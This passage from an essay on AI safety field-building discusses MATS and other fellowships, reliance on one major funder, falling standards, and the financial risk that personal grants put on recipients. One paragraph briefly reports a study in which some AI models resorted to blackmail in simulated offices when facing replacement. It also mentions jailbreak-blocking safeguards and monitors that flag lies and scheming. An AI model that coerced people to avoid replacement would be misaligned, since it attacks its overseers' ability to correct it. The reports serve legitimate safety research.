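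Critics disagree most about AI companies' own safety teams. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one reader warned that newcomers who can't contribute to research would get fewer chances to advance. Another thought that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and said that if this meant fewer people joining AI companies, it was "a plus not a minus".

Oliver Habryka made a related case in the comments on Kidd's essay. He thought an open Chinese model, Kimi K2, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's models, so AI companies' safety work had changed little. He also thought safety researchers' jobs at these companies had led many people to understate the risk. Kidd answered that he didn't think Anthropic's safety work had zero value, and that he would like more people there to prepare safeguards for more dangerous models. A third participant defended ordinary safety training, arguing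 that if models rarely lie, a monitor can flag every lie, and scheming can't be passed off as a common fault.

Some evidence suggests that this work affects products. Anthropic reports that one of its fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a handful of examples, and that the method became a key part of the safeguards on its more dangerous models. Other fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices and found that some resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. A company that wanted only reassuring results probably would not have published that finding. But these are Anthropic's own examples, and better safeguards also make it easier for a company to release and sell a stronger model.

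A rough calculation shows how much this dispute matters. Suppose that of 100 MATS alumni, 58 do safety work outside companies, 22 do it inside them and 10 work on capabilities. If the 22 achieve nothing, 58 people are helping and 10 are doing harm. If the 22 also do harm, 58 are helping and 32 are doing harm, and the programme does net harm only if each of the 32 does almost twice as much harm as each of the 58 does good. So a critic needs a very low opinion of the companies' safety teams, or of safety research in general, to conclude that MATS has made things worse.

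Averages could mislead here, however, because one founder can matter more than hundreds of employees. A reader of Bergal's post wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all resulted, loosely, from efforts to recruit people to work on existential risk, and that if the companies are counted, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. Anyone who blames recruitment for the companies should also credit it with a long public record of taking the problem seriously, which people now draw on in deciding what to do about AI.

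Bergal agreed, and doubted that a world without these companies would have gained much time. She added that so many other people now put money and work into AI that new recruits can hardly speed it up. Nobody can test the historical claim, but her point about the future is more convincing and is the one relevant to grants made now.

A funder can still ask, as one commenter on Kidd's essay did, why its money should train staff for very rich companies. The question also applies to programmes the companies run themselves. Anthropic's fellowship now has streams for reinforcement learning and for machine learning systems and performance, alongside AI safety and security. The first two can advance capabilities as easily as safety, so a place on the fellowship is now weaker evidence that someone is training for safety work.

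### Standards and fashions

Kidd says in his essay that he doesn't really understand the fear of growing too fast. He argues that programmes and funders can keep their standards high, forums can hide weak posts, and funders can slow growth later if they need to. He thinks a larger field would have more impact even if the average researcher were worse. He also blames a 2022 memo against "mass movement building" for holding the field back while AI companies grew two- or threefold a year.

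Habryka answered that people who fail to get in don't just leave. They believe the field owes them something, so they learn to imitate what its evaluators look for, or they press for lower standards. His example is elite universities, which face pressure to relax admissions and inflate grades. Another commenter mentioned "Eternal September", when newcomers began joining Usenet, an early internet forum, faster than its regulars could teach them its customs. Newcomers can absorb a field's knowledge and pass it on if they join slowly, but they mostly learn from each other if they join too fast.

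If nobody leaves a field that grows by 20% a year, 31% of the people in it have been there for less than two years. In a field that doubles every year, the share is 75%. The fellowships alone could bring AI safety closer to the second case. If 1,600 of this year's fellows joined the 1,100 people on McAleese's list, 59% of the total would be in their first year. If the field already had 3,000 people, the share would still be 35%.

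MATS offers the best evidence on whether standards have fallen, and people who know it well disagree. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and the share of mentor applicants it accepted fell from 100% to 27% over about the same period. Kidd reports that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test have all risen. Habryka thought it "very very obvious" that the median participant had got worse, and claimed that by the end of a recent programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd thought this was wrong.

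MATS's falling acceptance rate doesn't settle the argument because, as Habryka pointed out, the rate would also fall if more people were applying for the prestige or a well-paid job. He said a rising rate would count against his view. The rate did rise to 5.7% in summer 2026, but MATS was also offering more places, so the rise is a weak test of his claim.

A fellow who attended both the fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had gone down only slightly, though the earlier cohort also had more very weak members. Some people in the later cohort seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. Someone else suggested an innocent explanation for the decline: the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, and a programme can only admit those people once.

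Kidd and Habryka may both be right, because they value different things. Kidd agrees that more mentors now want people who can carry out experiments and care less about whether they know the strategic arguments, and he considers this an advantage. Habryka wants people who can judge which problems matter. A programme can easily get better at producing skilled experimenters while it gets worse at producing people with this judgement. If AI agents take over more of the experiments, the judgement will become more valuable, as Kidd himself expects.

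One MATS mentor worried less about whether technical researchers care about existential risk than about whether they try to understand deeply how intelligence works. At a recent poster session, most projects looked "pretty shallow" to him. Fellows have only three months, and their careers benefit most from projects that others can quickly recognise as good work. For his latest group, he chose people who would be happy to sit and think without feeling that they had to produce anything. An applicant with no doctorate or coding skills wrote that it had been incredibly hard to find mentors who offered this freedom.

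Large amounts of money could make the field worse. In the discussion of *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, one participant doubted that $100 billion a year could slow alignment research, because even today's wasteful system of cancer research achieves far more than 300 perfectly coordinated people would. Another answered that a field's typical researchers, rather than its best ones, decide which ideas spread. Psychology filled up with findings that didn't replicate because the median psychologist couldn't recognise bad statistics. Cancer research has clinical trials to show what works, while alignment has no comparable test. If a government spent $100 billion a year on alignment, he expected that over 90% of the field would be useless projects, and that the people working on them would then set its standards.

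The reply was that more funding eventually stops helping, but that alignment, still smaller than linguistics, had not reached that point. That is a good answer at the current scale, since Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for 2026 is about 1% of the imagined $100 billion budget. But funders already choose much of this work without a reliable test of what reduces the risk, so the concern about who sets the standards doesn't depend on a budget that large.

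Another commenter on Kidd's essay described how this could narrow the field. A company learns from its customers whether its product is any good, but an AI safety nonprofit learns mainly from funders, AI companies and what is prestigious in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the AI companies strongly influence what is prestigious there. People who want to build something large will therefore tend to build what AI companies or the main funder want.

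Kidd replied that MATS chooses some mentors for diversity, puts people who disagree on its selection committee and requires conflicts of interest to be declared. A critic had accused it of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on what he considered the real problems. Kidd said this meant two people and that the committee had made a hard decision. The critic later called MATS the best-run organisation he had encountered, but he still thought most of the field was working on the wrong things. If he is right, a committee of leading researchers is unlikely to correct the mistake, because most of them share it.

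### One large funder

When grantmakers discussed the shortage of money in 2023, an employee of the research organisation FAR AI warned of a "serious lack of diversity in funding". Most people's money came directly or indirectly from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Another participant believed that about two-thirds of the LTFF's money had historically come from Open Philanthropy, although the fund made its decisions fairly independently. Someone else put the share at about 40%.

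The person from FAR AI thought Open Philanthropy handled its position well, but called the situation "ultimately not a healthy dynamic". Open Philanthropy was careful about its power over grantees, and when it stopped supporting an organisation it could pay an *exit grant*, a last payment that gives the organisation time to find other money or close in an orderly way. Although an exit grant protects an organisation from a sudden loss of income, it doesn't provide a second opinion when the funder has misjudged the organisation.

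Suppose each of three funders wrongly rejects one good project in five. If they judge independently, all three will reject the same good project less than 1% of the time. If two of them follow the first, the rate is 20%. On the figures given earlier, Coefficient gave more than eight times as much to AI safety in 2025 as Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together, so a project that needs several million dollars has few other funders to turn to. An individual researcher who needs $50,000 has more choice, although some of the same people advise several of the smaller funders.

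Dependence may also make people careful about what they say. A researcher who thinks the main funder has the wrong strategy has a reason to keep quiet or to propose work the funder is more likely to support. It is hard to know how common this is because people who hold back leave no record. One commenter on Kidd's essay thought that Open Philanthropy had an outlook close to Anthropic's and that, until recently, its senior staff had often recommended jobs at AI companies as the best strategic choice. If so, applicants heard the same advice from the largest funder and from some of the largest employers.

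The expected donations from AI company staff would make the field less dependent on Coefficient, but would tie more of its funding to the share prices of the companies that safety researchers are supposed to scrutinise. The new donors would have to be willing to fund the companies' critics, and a fall in the value of AI companies could leave all of these donors with less to give at the same time. FTX's collapse showed how quickly promised grants can disappear when they come from one fortune.

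### People who give up a career

Personal grants put more of the risk on recipients than most jobs do. Suppose someone earning $150,000 a year leaves their job for a six-month grant of $50,000. If they start an equally well-paid job a month after the grant ends, they have lost $37,500 before tax. If it takes six months, they have lost $100,000. The earlier comparison of grants to newcomers with grants to established researchers left out this cost because it counted only what funders pay.

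No funder appears to have tracked the recipients whose money ran out, so it is unclear how often people end up in this position. The closest data come from MATS, which followed up its spring 2024 fellows about five months after the programme. It found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. But 33% of the fellows were doing independent research, which usually depends on short grants. The fellows had all passed a demanding selection, so people with only a short personal grant might well have done worse.

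There are signs of the same difficulty in Clay's data. Of his 647 people, 72 did another fellowship after the one he was studying, and one reader wondered how many of them needed the stipend more than the mentoring. Someone who had found a similar pattern at MATS compared it to students doing several internships. That comparison fits a 22-year-old, but for someone who has left a permanent job, a second fellowship may mean that the first one didn't lead to a job. Clay's data may also leave out many people who left the field. They cover 218 people from MATS, while MATS counts 446 fellows, and the same reader suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to list the fellowship on LinkedIn.

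Newcomers may find few jobs open to them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small count of advertisements at eight AI safety organisations, found many more posts with explicitly senior titles than entry-level posts. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. This is only a rough guide, because most job titles gave no sign of seniority and organisations fill many posts without advertising. But it fits with employers telling MATS that they are short of people to supervise juniors.

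First-person accounts are rare, and the fullest is still Richard Möhn's, which covers four years of trying from southern Japan. A reader of *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* described "huge numbers" of people with valuable skills outside research who want to work in AI safety and have no idea how to contribute. Another reader was struggling to find funding for a training programme they wanted to start. Marius Hobbhahn's LTFF grant eased his worries about money, but someone who found no job after such a grant might look back on that reassurance less favourably.

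Expanding the field can also draw people away from other causes. One of Bergal's readers had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressured to work on AI whatever their skills, and asked why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Others replied that the field needs far more than researchers, and one knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk, though two successes don't show that most such moves make sense. Kairos has tried to word its decisions to nudge people who might do more good elsewhere towards other options, without discouraging those who would take one rejection too seriously. That is sensible, but a funder is better placed to have this conversation before someone leaves their job.

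### Which harms come with a personal grant?

Bergal suggests judging each intervention by its effect on the people it reaches, and says someone can doubt much field-building work and still support some of it. Habryka also thinks some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. He asks whether a programme mostly moves people into jobs that reward them for building more powerful AI, or into positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening.

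By his test, a grant for independent research looks better than a fellowship at an AI company, because no employer benefits from the grantee's conclusions. The advantage is smaller for a career-transition grant that pays for machine learning training, since an AI company may make the grantee the best job offer when the grant ends. Almost any growth in technical training therefore carries the risk that people will move into capabilities work.

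Fast growth can also lower standards, whether newcomers arrive through grants, fellowships or ordinary jobs. Personal grants can counter the narrowing of ideas by giving someone with an unfashionable approach two years of funding, but they can also add to it if they last only six months and require a publishable result before renewal.

Individuals are the most exposed to the risks of depending on one funder and ending up without work. An organisation can have reserves, several donors and perhaps an exit grant, while a person whose renewal fails may have only a few weeks' savings. Two extra months of pay at the LTFF's usual rate would cost about $17,000, or more than 40% of a $40,000 grant, so few funders could offer it to everyone. Deciding on renewals two months before the money runs out would give grantees the same notice and cost almost nothing. Funders could also tell applicants, before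 they quit their jobs, what share of earlier grantees got a second grant or a job.
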